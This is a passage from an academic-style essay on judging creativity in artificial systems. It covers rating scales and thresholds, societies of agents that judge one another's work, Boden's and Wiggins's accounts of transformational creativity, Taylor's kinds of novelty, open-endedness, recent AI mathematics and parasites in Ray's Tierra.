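| Rating ÷ 5 | 0.400 | 0.384 |
| (Rating − 1) ÷ 4 | 0.250 | 0.281 |

Which flock scores higher depends on the conversion, even though the ratings are the same. Simonton's 2012 paper requires a true zero, which favours subtracting 1 if a rating of 1 means "none at all". If it means only "very little", neither conversion is clearly right. Rankings are even less suitable, because the flock ranked last may still have some value.

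Ritchie's criteria have a similar problem, because the results depend on a quality threshold that the evaluator chooses. He discusses Pablo Gervás's evaluation of WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse, in which volunteers rated 168 of its poems. With a threshold of 0.7, only 24 per cent of the poems counted as good, compared with 50 per cent at 0.5 and 68 per cent at 0.3.

Comparing a system's output with human work can make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. In another study that Ritchie reviews, Haenen and Rauchas tested a program that composes melodies. Sixteen of its 21 melodies passed a threshold in the middle of the rating scale, but only eight passed when the threshold was the average rating of human-composed melodies. Film of real birds could provide a similar standard for simulated flocks, at least if the aim is realism.

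The question put to the judges matters too. Dupond is a program that paraphrases sentences by replacing some of the words. People compared its output with the original sentences, and Ritchie reports the results for two ways of choosing synonyms, one preferring words with few senses and the other preferring words with many:

| Average quality, measured by | Synonyms with few senses | Synonyms with many senses |
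| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the same meaning | 0.495 | 0.426 |
| Being easier to understand | 0.238 | 0.294 |

On average, synonyms with few senses preserved the meaning better, while synonyms with many senses made the paraphrase easier to understand. Both are reasonable measures of a paraphrase's quality. However, synonyms with few senses did better on both measures when the comparison used the share of paraphrases scoring above 0.5 instead of the average score.

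Judges who answer the same question can also reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a spiralling flock and a ring are equally original and surprising, so that *c* is 0.72 times the utility of each. Animators rate the spiral's utility at 0.8 and the ring's at 0.5, while biologists rate them at 0.3 and 0.6. The spiral then has the higher *c* with the animators (0.576 to 0.360), and the ring has the higher *c* with the biologists (0.432 to 0.216). Averaging the two groups' ratings gives both flocks a utility of 0.55, so they tie, even though neither group rated them equally.

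Evaluators can prevent some of this by choosing the scale, the thresholds and the judges before they see any results. Gervás suggested setting thresholds in advance, based on the domain and the system's aims. Choosing in advance stops people from adjusting the numbers until their favourite wins, but it doesn't make the original choice correct. It also helps to repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. If the new formation beats familiar flocking under all of them, the verdict is fairly secure. If the order changes, as it does for the spiral and the ring, it is better to report the separate scores and say whose values each one reflects.

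## Letting the agents judge one another's work

So far, all the judgements have come from viewers, animators and project teams, who are outside the system. The Drawbots never preferred one mark to another. A critic can therefore say that only humans value the output of such systems. One possible answer is to build agents that judge one another's work and keep, copy or ignore it accordingly. An observer could then find out what the agents favour without asking whether any person likes it.

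### Csikszentmihalyi's field of judges

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi at first believed that creativity happens entirely inside a person's mind. A long study of young artists in Chicago helped change his view. The women in art school showed at least as much creative potential as the men, but twenty years later several of the men and none of the women had achieved outstanding recognition.

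Csikszentmihalyi (1997), in *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, argues that creativity arises from an individual, a domain and a field together. The individual produces something new. The domain, such as music or chemistry, holds the existing works and rules, without which nothing could count as new. The field is the group of people entitled to decide what enters the domain. A few leading physics professors were enough to certify Einstein's ideas. Selection in art is severe. Over half a million Americans gave their occupation as "artist" in a census, but people in a national survey knew of fewer than two living artists on average.

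Csikszentmihalyi argues that a work is not creative until the field accepts it. Before then, he says, "we might have originality but not creativity". On this view, Van Gogh's paintings became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors interpreted them by new criteria. He dismisses the question of whether Van Gogh would have been creative without their reinterpretation as too metaphysical for science.

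This is hard to accept, because the paintings did not change. It also means we could never say that a field has made a mistake. If one of the women from the art school had painted superb paintings that no gallery would show, Csikszentmihalyi would have to call them original but not creative. Dorin and Korb kept value out of their definition to avoid this kind of result.

The model is still useful for simulations, whether or not the field's approval is what makes a work creative. A programmer can represent the domain as an archive, the individuals as agents that make things, and the field as the same agents when they evaluate one another's work. The field's approval can then count as one kind of value.

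### Saunders and Gero's curious agents

In 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero of the University of Sydney built such a society, called the Digital Clockwork Muse. It had no more than about twenty agents, which evolved abstract images. Motz (2025), in *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, sets out the algorithm. At each time step, an agent does roughly the following:

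1. It makes a new image by varying its current one.
2. It measures the image's novelty with a self-organising map, a small neural network that arranges the images it has seen on a grid, with similar ones close together. An image that fits nowhere on the grid is novel.
3. It converts novelty into interest, using a curve that peaks at moderate novelty.
4. If its interest exceeds a threshold, it sends the image to another agent.
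5. The receiver works out its own interest in the image and sends this number back as credit. If the number is high enough, the receiver also submits the image to the domain. If the image interests it more than its own current one, it adopts the image and develops it further.

An agent whose interest stays low for some time gets "bored" and fetches an image from the domain. Only the receiver of an image can submit it to the domain, so each agent acts as a gatekeeper for other agents' work and cannot submit its own.

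The curve in step 3 is called the Wundt curve, after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. It reflects the idea that people are bored by what is too familiar and put off by what is too strange. Motz calculates it as a reward minus a penalty. If *x* is the novelty of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the agent's preferred novelty, then for most values of *p* the interest is:

*H*(*x*) = Φ((*x* − *p* + 0.2) / 0.15) − 1.2 × Φ((*x* − *p* − 0.2) / 0.15)

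Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The reward sets in at lower novelty than the penalty, so interest rises, peaks very close to *p* and then falls. For two agents with different tastes, the formula gives:

| Novelty of the image | Interest if *p* = 0.3 | Interest if *p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
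| 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When Saunders and Gero gave their agents different degrees of curiosity, the agents formed cliques, groups that exchanged work and credit among themselves but hardly at all with outsiders. The table suggests that this happened because agents with different tastes earn little credit from each other. For example, one agent in the table strongly likes an image with a novelty of 0.7, while the other slightly dislikes it.

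Memory could widen the gap. Each agent measures novelty against the images it has seen, so when two groups exchange fewer images, each group's work becomes stranger to the other. Strange work earns less credit, so the groups exchange even less. The cliques are emergent because none of the rules refers to groups. But Saunders and Gero chose the agents' tastes, and Motz says these small societies needed artificial constraints to form cliques.

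### The spirograph experiment

Cliques don't show whether a society of judges produces better work than a single agent would. *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* (Linkola, Takala and Toivonen, 2016) tested this for novelty alone, using spirographs, the looping patterns a pen draws when it is fixed to a gear rolling around another gear. The radius of the rolling gear and the pen's distance from its centre determine each image.

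In the standard set-up, 16 agents each start at a random pair of numbers and can remember 32 images. In every round, each agent tries 16 nearby pairs and moves to the one whose image is most novel, meaning furthest from the nearest image in its memory. Distance is the pixel difference between two small greyscale images.

Each agent then exercises self-criticism by withholding its image if the novelty is below 3.2. Any agent can also veto another's image if the novelty, measured against the vetoing agent's memory, is below 3.2. The remaining image with the highest average novelty enters the domain, and each agent memorises three images from the domain before the next round. The run ends when the domain holds 200 images.

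Suppose three agents score one image 3.9, 3.5 and 2.9, and all three score another 3.3. The first has the higher average (3.43), so it would win a simple vote. With the veto, the agent that scored it 2.9 rejects the first image, and the second enters the domain.

Linkola and colleagues measured each image's distance from the nearest image already in the domain and averaged the results. Picking 200 random points gave 1.14, while societies of two or more agents scored between 3.5 and 3.9. Random picking is a weak baseline because it rejects nothing. A fairer one is a single program that sampled the whole space, remembered the entire domain and applied the same threshold. Societies of about four or more agents matched or beat this program, and those with up to about 16 agents also needed fewer rounds. Total memory and search capacity were the same for every size of society, so larger groups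 had no advantage in resources.

The veto raised novelty much more than self-criticism did at the same threshold, and using both was practically no better than using the veto alone. This makes sense because self-criticism compares an image with the 32 in its maker's memory, while 16 agents with a veto compare it with up to 512. Self-criticism was still useful because it kept agents from submitting weak candidates, so the other agents had fewer images to judge.

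Strict judges can also stop a society from accepting almost any new work. At a veto threshold of 3.84, only about one image passed every two rounds, and the number of rounds needed rose steeply. Spirographs are never much more than 4.5 apart, so the room for sufficiently different images runs out. Linkola and colleagues found a similar turning point when agents searched for different colours in a picture.

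When agents refilled their whole memory from the domain in every round, they forgot their own work and repeated themselves, and the average novelty of each agent's own output fell by about half. The novelty of the domain hardly changed, presumably because the other agents rejected the repeats. A society can therefore be inventive even when its members repeat themselves, which is another reason to specify whose novelty is being measured.

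The experiment is good evidence that agents can make a collection more varied by judging one another's work. But the agents pursued almost exactly what the final score measured, so the result doesn't show that the images were worth having. Linkola and colleagues left surprise and value for later work. They suggested that agents could also vote on aesthetics but use the veto less, since taste is more subjective than novelty. If 16 agents could each veto images on taste, only images that none of them disliked would survive.

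### Hundreds of agents

To test whether cliques would form without artificial constraints in a much larger society, Motz rebuilt the Digital Clockwork Muse with populations of 20, 50, 100, 250 and 500 agents. Most agents preferred a novelty close to 0.5, but some preferred much more or much less. Agents sent their better images to randomly chosen others, and the number of recipients ranged from one to the whole population. All agents had the same thresholds for sharing an image and for adding it to the domain. These thresholds changed with the population's recent ratings so that roughly the top fifth of images passed.

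Motz set the test for cliques in advance. Modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within groups than they would by chance, had to stay above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. It briefly passed 0.3 early in some runs but fell below 0.1 after about 2,000 steps, so the cliques failed the test.

By contrast, the network diagram for 100 agents and four recipients per image shows four neat clusters, each around a central agent. A reader who saw only the diagram would probably conclude that cliques had formed, which is a good reason to choose the measure beforehand, as Motz did.

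Random delivery may explain the failure. An agent that shares a fifth of its images with four others makes about 4,000 deliveries in 5,000 steps, or around 40 to each of the other 99 agents. Even agents with different tastes will accept something from each other in that time, so a network that records every exchange will connect nearly everyone. The 500-agent society stayed more fragmented, with many clusters of two to five agents. But each step took 15 to 30 seconds, so Motz could only test it with one or two recipients per image, and the fragmentation may be due to the lack of contact.

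In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, Nomura and Horii (2026) used only 14 agents but restricted who could meet whom by placing them in two clusters of seven with a few links between them. The artefacts were pairs of numbers. Each agent interpreted artefacts with a neural network and compared its interpretations with its neighbours'. When making an artefact, an agent looked for one that departed from its neighbours' shared interpretations but that it could still interpret with its own network. When learning, it adjusted its network towards those shared interpretations. It was more likely to accept a neighbour's artefact into its memory if that artefact did better than one it already held, by the measure it used when making its own.

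Over 5,000 steps, agents in the same cluster came to interpret artefacts more similarly. The artefacts they made also became more similar until about step 1,500, after which individual agents began to make artefacts unlike anyone else's. In the second half of the run, the clusters increasingly rejected each other's interpretations. Agent 0, which had links to both clusters, stopped exchanging artefacts with its own cluster and often exchanged them with the other.

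Groups lasted in this model, whereas they had dissolved in Motz's, but they largely followed the network that Nomura and Horii had drawn, which the agents could not alter. In both studies, the designer decided which agents could reach which others, and that seems to have mattered a great deal. Agent 0's move to a different group is more interesting, because the network allowed it but did not require it.

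Other researchers have used language models as the agents. In *Creative Agents*, Imasato, Miyazawa and colleagues (2025) simulated Csikszentmihalyi's model with "virtual artists" and compared isolated artists with artists in a society. Their results suggest that artists in a society may do better. But people and a language model rated the works for this comparison, so the final judgement again came from outside the simulated society.

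### Did the designer supply the standard?

A critic can accept all these results and still object that the designer supplied the standard. Saunders and Gero wrote the curve that makes moderate novelty attractive, so the agents only apply their designers' idea of what is interesting many times over.

The objection holds for the curve, but the designer doesn't decide which images earn credit, because that depends on what each agent has seen. The images can also spread without a human observer liking them. This partly answers the original complaint, but only in the limited sense in which a scribble had value to a Drawbot.

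Some models have the designer specify less. *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026) rejects assigning each agent a creativity score. Its agents produce ideas from a memory of linked concepts, and changing one property of that memory makes some agents more creative than others. The designer still influences how creative each agent is, but by setting up its memory instead of assigning a score.

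Jennings (2010), in *Developing Creativity*, proposes "creative autonomy" as the criterion for showing that software is more than an extension of its developer's creativity. Lecture slides from Aalto University break this down into three requirements. The system must evaluate its creations without asking an outside source. It must change its standards without being told when or how. And the changes must not be purely random, which rules out a program that just keeps picking a new preferred level of novelty at random. Jennings adds that, paradoxically, such a system needs a society of other creators and critics. Being influenced by others is therefore compatible with autonomy, as it is for human artists.

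It helps to distinguish three kinds of standard:

- A fixed standard gives an image the same verdict whatever the agent has seen. A rule that prefers bright images is an example.
- A shifting standard gives different verdicts after different experiences, but does so by a rule that stays the same.
- A replaceable standard is one whose rule the agent itself can change. For example, an agent might stop caring about moderate novelty and start to favour symmetry.

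An experiment could tell them apart. Copy an agent, show one copy mostly spirals and the other mostly rings for 1,000 steps, and then have both accept or reject the same 100 new images, with their memories frozen. Next, try to predict each copy's verdicts from the designer's original rule and that copy's memory. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Standard | Verdicts on which the copies agree | Verdicts that the original rule predicts |
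| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 100 | 100 |
| Shifting | 60 | 100 |
| Replaced | 60 | 65 |

A low number in the last column could also come from noisy verdicts, which is the case if the same copy contradicts itself when it sees the images again. Repeating the whole run with the same images and different random numbers is also worthwhile. If the agent arrives at an unrelated standard each time, the change was probably random, and Jennings's last requirement isn't met.

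By this test, the agents in all the image-making societies above have shifting standards, since they compare new images with remembered ones. In the spirograph experiment, the memories change but the threshold stays at 3.2. In Motz's society the thresholds change too, but each agent's preferred novelty doesn't. Nomura and Horii's agents change their standards the most, because they relearn how to interpret artefacts, but they can't give up the aim of differing from their neighbours' interpretations. Nomura and Horii acknowledge that their model can't capture shifts in which "the representational framework itself is restructured". None of these agents can replace its standard, so the objection applies to them all.

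A determined critic would still object if the agent could replace its own standard, because the designer must have written the rule for replacing it. Taken that far, the objection would also apply to people, as Turing argued in his reply to Lovelace. Jennings requires only that nobody direct the agent's change of standard.

However, the critic has a fair point that a designer could write a menu of ten standards in advance and program the agent to switch between them when it gets bored. The agent's verdicts would then depart from the original rule, and it would seem to have replaced its standard. The prediction should therefore use everything the designer wrote about standards, including the menu and the rule for switching. If this predicts 98 of the 100 verdicts, the agent was still using the designer's standard.

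## Whether a system can go beyond what its rules allow

An agent that picks from a menu of ten standards will never adopt an eleventh, and critics worry that everything else a program does is limited in the same way. Its rules, starting state and any input determine what it can produce, so anything new it does was already possible from the start. Critics conclude that such a system can explore a conceptual space but never transform it.

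*Thinking Outside the Box* (2011), which deals with programs that rewrite themselves, gives a strong version of this objection. A deterministic program follows a single path, and any constraint it encounters was already implicit in the program, so transformational creativity is impossible. Critics can also cite Boden, who wrote in a passage quoted on a lecture slide, *Creativity identified with transformation*, that the rules behind familiar ideas can also produce a merely novel idea, but not a genuinely original one. By that standard, the highway that Langton's ant builds is merely novel, because the ant builds it by the same rule as its first few turns.

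### Boden on artificial life

Boden nevertheless thought that evolving programs could transform a space. In *Creativity and ALife* (2015), she extended her three types of creativity from human thought to living things. Soros, Adams and colleagues explain in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) that she counted the evolution of species, the development of an embryo and the formation of single cells as "biological creativity". Combination produces new large molecules from existing parts. Exploration produces variants of a known type, such as another version of a familiar protein. Transformation produces forms that were impossible within the assumed space of possibilities. Boden was distinguishing between processes, so all three can contribute to a single organism.

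A genetic algorithm, the kind of program that evolved the Drawbots, copies its fitter candidates with random changes. Boden describes such algorithms as metarules, which change other rules while staying the same themselves. This lets her reply to the critics that transformation requires only some of the rules to change.

She also thought that evolutionary programs could achieve even radical transformations if they received input from outside the program. An experiment with real circuits shows what such input can add. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. (Jon Bird later worked on the Drawbots.) The target was 25,000 cycles a second, and the program tested each circuit physically instead of simulating it.

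Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby PCs, then amplified them, although nobody had given the program any information about radio waves. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a high score.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced a new sensor like this, because the experimenter has to specify how each stimulus affects the sensors and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. A simulated laboratory would probably have contained no radio waves.

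A critic could reply that the transistors obeyed the laws of physics throughout, so the circuit also only reached a point that its rules permitted. The same is true of Kekulé's brain when he thought of the benzene ring. If "the rules" include the laws of physics, no person has ever gone beyond the rules either, so the objection needs a narrower account of which rules count.

### Wiggins's formalisation

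The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, supplies one. His framework has four main parts:

- *U*, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones.
- *R* is a set of rules that selects the conceptual space *C* from *U*. For example, *R* might determine what counts as a chorale in the style of Bach.
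- *T* is a set of rules for searching, which represents a particular creator's technique. It takes the concepts under consideration and produces the next ones to consider.
- *E* is a set of rules for evaluating the results.

Boden had not separated *R* from *T*. An expert organist and a beginner who are both trying to harmonise a tune in Bach's style share *R*, but their techniques are very different. Some chorales may fit the style and still be out of the beginner's reach. Learning a better technique changes *T* and makes them reachable without changing the style. Wiggins calls this T-transformational creativity. Changing the style itself is R-transformational, which is what Boden meant by transformation.

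A technique can also lead outside the conceptual space, which Wiggins calls aberration. If some of the results found there are valuable, widening the rules *R* to include them may be sensible.

His main result is that transformation is exploration at a higher level. Rules can be written in a language, so the possible sets of rules form a universe that a system can search just as it searches for chorales. The search uses rules about which rule sets are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are worth having. At a minimum, a change of rules is worth making if it admits a new concept that *E* values. Kekulé changed the rule about the shape of molecules, but chemists judged the ring by a test they already used, which was whether it explained the data.

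Boden replied that exploration and transformation still differ, because exploration keeps all the initial rules and transformation changes some of them. I don't think the two views conflict, because the same event can be a transformation of the space of molecules and an exploration of the space of rules about molecules.

Transformation is not always the greater achievement. Wiggins points out that a change to *R* might add only one dull concept to the space, while an explorer might find something wonderful that everyone else had missed.

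*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The model first proposes a change to the rules, then looks for a solution under the new ones, while the requirements of the task stay fixed. The method keeps a rule change only if it preserves the core difficulty of the task and allows meaningfully different kinds of solutions.

### A swarm whose steering rules mutate

A small example makes it easier to see what Wiggins's result does to the objection. Suppose four boids move on an endless grid. At each step, a boid turns a quarter-turn left, turns a quarter-turn right or keeps its heading, and then moves forward one cell. It senses only whether there is a neighbour close by on its left and whether there is one on its right. A table determines its response:

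| Neighbours sensed | Original table | Mutated table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Straight | Left |
| On the left only | Right | Right |
| On the right only | Left | Left |
| On both sides | Straight | Straight |

*U* contains every way the boids could move. Over ten steps, four boids make 40 three-way choices, so there are 3⁴⁰ possible motions from any given start, or about 12 billion billion. The original table produces one of them. If *R* is the table, *C* contains the motions it produces from all possible starts. *T* chooses which starts to try, for example by shifting one boid by one cell. *E* accepts a motion if every boid is within ten cells of its starting point after 1,000 steps, perhaps because the swarm is guarding something.

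Under the original table, a boid that senses no neighbours always flies straight, so no starting conditions can make a lone boid circle. If the four boids start far apart and head away from each other, each ends up 1,000 cells from where it began.

Suppose a mutation changes the first entry to "left". A lone boid then goes round a two-by-two block forever, and *E* accepts the result. The mutation has changed *R* to allow a valuable motion that the old table ruled out. This is a transformation in Boden's sense, though a very modest one.

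At the higher level, the program is exploring. Four entries with three options each give 3⁴, or 81, possible tables, and any table can be turned into any other in at most four mutations. None of the 81 lets a boid respond to light. If the designer adds a light sensor, there are eight situations and 6,561 tables. If mutations can instead add any of ten sensors from a list, the largest table has 4,096 rows, and the number of ways to fill it in has 1,955 digits. No swarm could try all of these tables, but none of them would let a boid respond to anything that is not on the designer's list.

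The objection therefore applies again one level up, but in a weaker form. It shows that the designer determined how far the system could transform its space, not that a rule-following system can't transform its space. Designers can set this limit narrowly or broadly.

The verdict also depends on the starting point, which *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues we must fix to tell transformation from well-prepared exploration. The mutation transforms the space if we start from the original table, but explores it if we start from the whole program, including its mutations. We could also let *R* be whatever viewers agree to call flocking. The table would then be part of the swarm's technique, and the circling loners would be an aberration.

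Wiggins himself would probably not call the mutation transformational. He thinks a creator must in some sense be aware of its rules to transform them, and he calls happy accidents "serendipitous" creativity. The program reads and rewrites its own table, but blindly. This requirement would also exclude biological evolution, which Boden counted as transformational. An observer can still record that the rules changed, and what the change made possible, without deciding between Wiggins and Boden.

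### Taylor's three kinds of novelty

In an evolving system, observers often have to describe what appears without knowing which rules changed. The artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, classifies novelty by how much the observer's description has to change. He builds on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others, who distinguish a model, which describes a particular system, from a metamodel, which contains the concepts used to build the model. Taylor's examples come from simulated creatures that evolve their own bodies:

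| Kind of novelty | What has to change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | Nothing | Limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | The model, but not its concepts | Legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | The concepts themselves | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Legs count as expansive only if the metamodel already has a concept such as "moving forward on land".

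By this classification, the mutation that makes lone boids circle is expansive. The observer has to correct one entry in the table, but can still describe the behaviour using "neighbour" and "turn". A response to light would be transformational because describing it needs a new concept. Changing *R* is therefore not enough for transformation by Taylor's standard, at least when *R* is the steering table. He says in a footnote that his three kinds fit closely with Boden's exploratory, combinational and transformational creativity, but his expansive kind matches combinational creativity only loosely, since the circling boids didn't come from combining familiar ideas. Soros and colleagues note that researchers have mapped the two schemes onto each other in different ways.

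Banzhaf and his co-authors also disagree with Taylor about whether a repeated change counts as a transformation. For Banzhaf and his co-authors, the first evolution of flight adds a concept to the metamodel, so flight evolving in a second lineage is not a transformation. Taylor counts the second case too, because he always compares with the initial model. He does this because each such event opens up new possibilities for the creatures involved.

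Taylor accepts much of what the critics say. In biology, he writes, the extra space of possibilities "was always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry. The appearance of wings shows that the observer's model was too small, not that the world's possibilities have grown. But evolution still had to find a way into that part of the space, and most simulations are bad at finding such ways.

Parts of a physical system have many properties at once, so a part that evolved for one job can prove useful for another. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that supported the gills of fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became part of the ear. Taylor calls a part a transdomain bridge when it opens up a new domain in this way. The tracks on the circuit board did something similar when they served as an aerial. A boid in the toy swarm has only a position and a heading. It makes no noise,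 for example, so other boids could not evolve to listen for it.

Hard-coding a way for the rules to change helps only up to a point because, as Taylor notes, the rules could then change only in ways the designer had provided, as with the list of ten sensors. He suggests building the mechanisms of change out of the system's own components, so that those mechanisms can evolve too. Another option, which he says Boden also discussed, is to let programs use the internet, where trading agents might find data sources their designer didn't know about.

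### Open-endedness

Even a real transformation may happen only once. Researchers in artificial life are more interested in open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing new kinds of things. They disagree about what kinds of novelty it requires. Taylor counts an endless supply of exploratory novelties as open-ended, because even a finite space may be too large to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that Banzhaf's definition requires the system to keep changing the space itself. This is extremely hard, because anything found by searching the enlarged space counts only as variation until the next change.

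Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, avoid the question of which rules changed. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artefact after another and keeps trying to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

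- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is an artefact *T*′ after *T* that is even harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: seeing more artefacts always helps, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Suppose an observer predicts the runs of three swarms, with these invented errors:

| Swarm | Run 30, after seeing 10 | Run 40, after seeing 10 | Run 40, after seeing 20 |
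| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, random starts | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Unrelated new rules each time, from an ever wider range | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| New rules that build on earlier ones | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The fixed swarm is learnable, but its later runs are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a television showing static. The second swarm keeps getting harder to predict, but watching more runs doesn't help an observer predict the next one, as with a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels. Only the third swarm is both novel and learnable. The scattered flock that scored well on nearest-neighbour novelty would fail this test, because an observer soon learns what scatter looks like.

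No finite record can prove that a system will meet these conditions forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended up to that point.

The result also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but for a student of aerospace engineering they are both novel and learnable.

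A system can be open-ended in this sense without changing its basic rules. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that learned partly by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat experts and that the experts could learn from. The rules of Go stayed the same, so *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes AlphaGo's move 37 as exploratory. Even if the critics are right that AlphaGo never transformed its space, it would still be open-ended for a human observer.

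Soros and colleagues conclude that open-endedness and creativity, as researchers in the two fields use the terms, are not generally identical either, and they list possible differences as questions for further work. One possible difference is value, which most definitions of creativity require and many definitions of open-endedness don't. In Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the interesting features are the ones the observer chooses to predict. But an observer could choose to predict the boids' headings, and learn a great deal about them, without finding any of the flocks valuable.

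Another difference is continuity. Soros and colleagues ask whether people who study computational creativity would still call a system creative if it soon ran out of new and valuable things to make. I think they should, at least for what it made before it ran out. A swarm that finds one excellent formation and repeats it forever is not open-ended, but it may have been creative once, just as we would still call a novelist creative who stopped after one great book. Conversely, a swarm could produce learnable novelties for years that have no value to its agents, its designer or any audience.

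### Language models and the mathematics of late 2026

Franceschelli and Musolesi's *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026) argued that agents built on language models can combine and explore but do not reach transformational creativity, because they cannot abandon the dimensions that define a domain. One example of what would count was a new non-Euclidean geometry. AI has since produced mathematics that is a demanding test of this claim. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. In December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing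 "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof of the main result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results make it hard to accept one of Franceschelli and Musolesi's reasons, that a model of human language remains subject to human limits. However, mathematicians had already posed the Riemann and Poincaré questions, and the exotic spheres satisfy the existing definition of a smooth space. In Wiggins's terms, the model's technique reached a part of the space that no human technique had reached, but *R*, the rules that define the space, stayed the same. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) proves, within its own graphical model of science, that changing axioms has the most transformative potential. Non-Euclidean geometry replaced one of Euclid's axioms, but the exotic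 spheres required no such change. They therefore don't refute Franceschelli and Musolesi's conclusion, though a new framework in the Riemann proof or in one of the hundreds of October manuscripts still could.

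## Applying the criteria to evolved and trained populations

A system can do things that are new, surprising and valuable without ever transforming its conceptual space. To judge whether its behaviour meets these three criteria, an evaluator must specify the candidate for credit, the reference set, the observer and the standard of value. These choices differ between programs that evolve by copying themselves, agents trained to play hide-and-seek, and groups of language models.

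### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he describes starting it with a single program of 80 instructions. This ancestor measures its own length, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block and begins again.

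Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or run the instructions there. Tierra gives each program short turns on the processor. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, Tierra starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. It also flips bits at random. Ray gave the programs no goal, so the ones that leave the most copies spread.

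A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Programs locate parts of their code by searching for marker patterns. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a flipped bit turns 1100 into 1110, the program measures its length only up to the start of the copying routine, getting 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacks that routine. The offspring still searches for 1100, and if a neighbour within a few hundred instructions has that pattern, the offspring runs the neighbour's routine.

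Other types followed over about a billion executed instructions. Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until parasites with 51 instructions overcame this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The survivors evolved into programs that could reproduce only next to similar programs, and "cheaters" of 27 instructions then settled between them and captured their processor time.

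The parasitism clearly depends on interaction. Ray found that the 45-instruction parasite could not reproduce alone but coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor, so no single program is a good candidate for the credit. Ray deserves some credit because he let programs run one another's instructions, and he notes that such design choices determine which relationships are possible. But he wrote the ancestor only to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. The best candidate is the whole population, changing by mutation and selection.

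The parasites were new to Tierra but not to nature, and Ray recognised them because he knew parasites from the rain forest. A program he found after a run of fifteen billion instructions was also new only to Tierra. The ancestor's copying loop uses four steps to copy each instruction and two to keep the loop going, so copying three instructions takes 18 steps. The evolved program copied three instructions in each pass through the loop, which takes 14 steps. Programmers already knew this trick as "unrolling the loop".

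Ray is a well-informed observer, and he was surprised. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls that he expected to spend years improving the design, but that parasites appeared on the first night, 3 January 1990. In *Digital Darwinism* (Messenger, 1992), he told the University of Delaware's magazine that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce all these types. He had imagined a "digital jungle" of evolving programs ten years earlier, though, so he expected novelty in general but could not say what kind.

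When Ray presented his plan in October 1989, four other experts, including Christopher Langton, warned him that random changes to machine code would produce only junk. Their warning is weaker evidence that his results were surprising than it seems, because they were talking about ordinary machine languages, and Ray then designed one that tolerated random changes better.

The parasite was likely to appear under Tierra's rules. The ancestor has 400 bits, and copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so the crucial bit should flip about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. A birth takes just over 800 executed instructions, so copying errors alone should produce this parasite every 4 to 10 million instructions, and random flips in memory make it more frequent. Ray reports that parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions. Anyone with the program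 listing could have done this calculation in advance, but only if they already suspected that this bit mattered, which is the kind of difficulty the emergence test is meant to detect.

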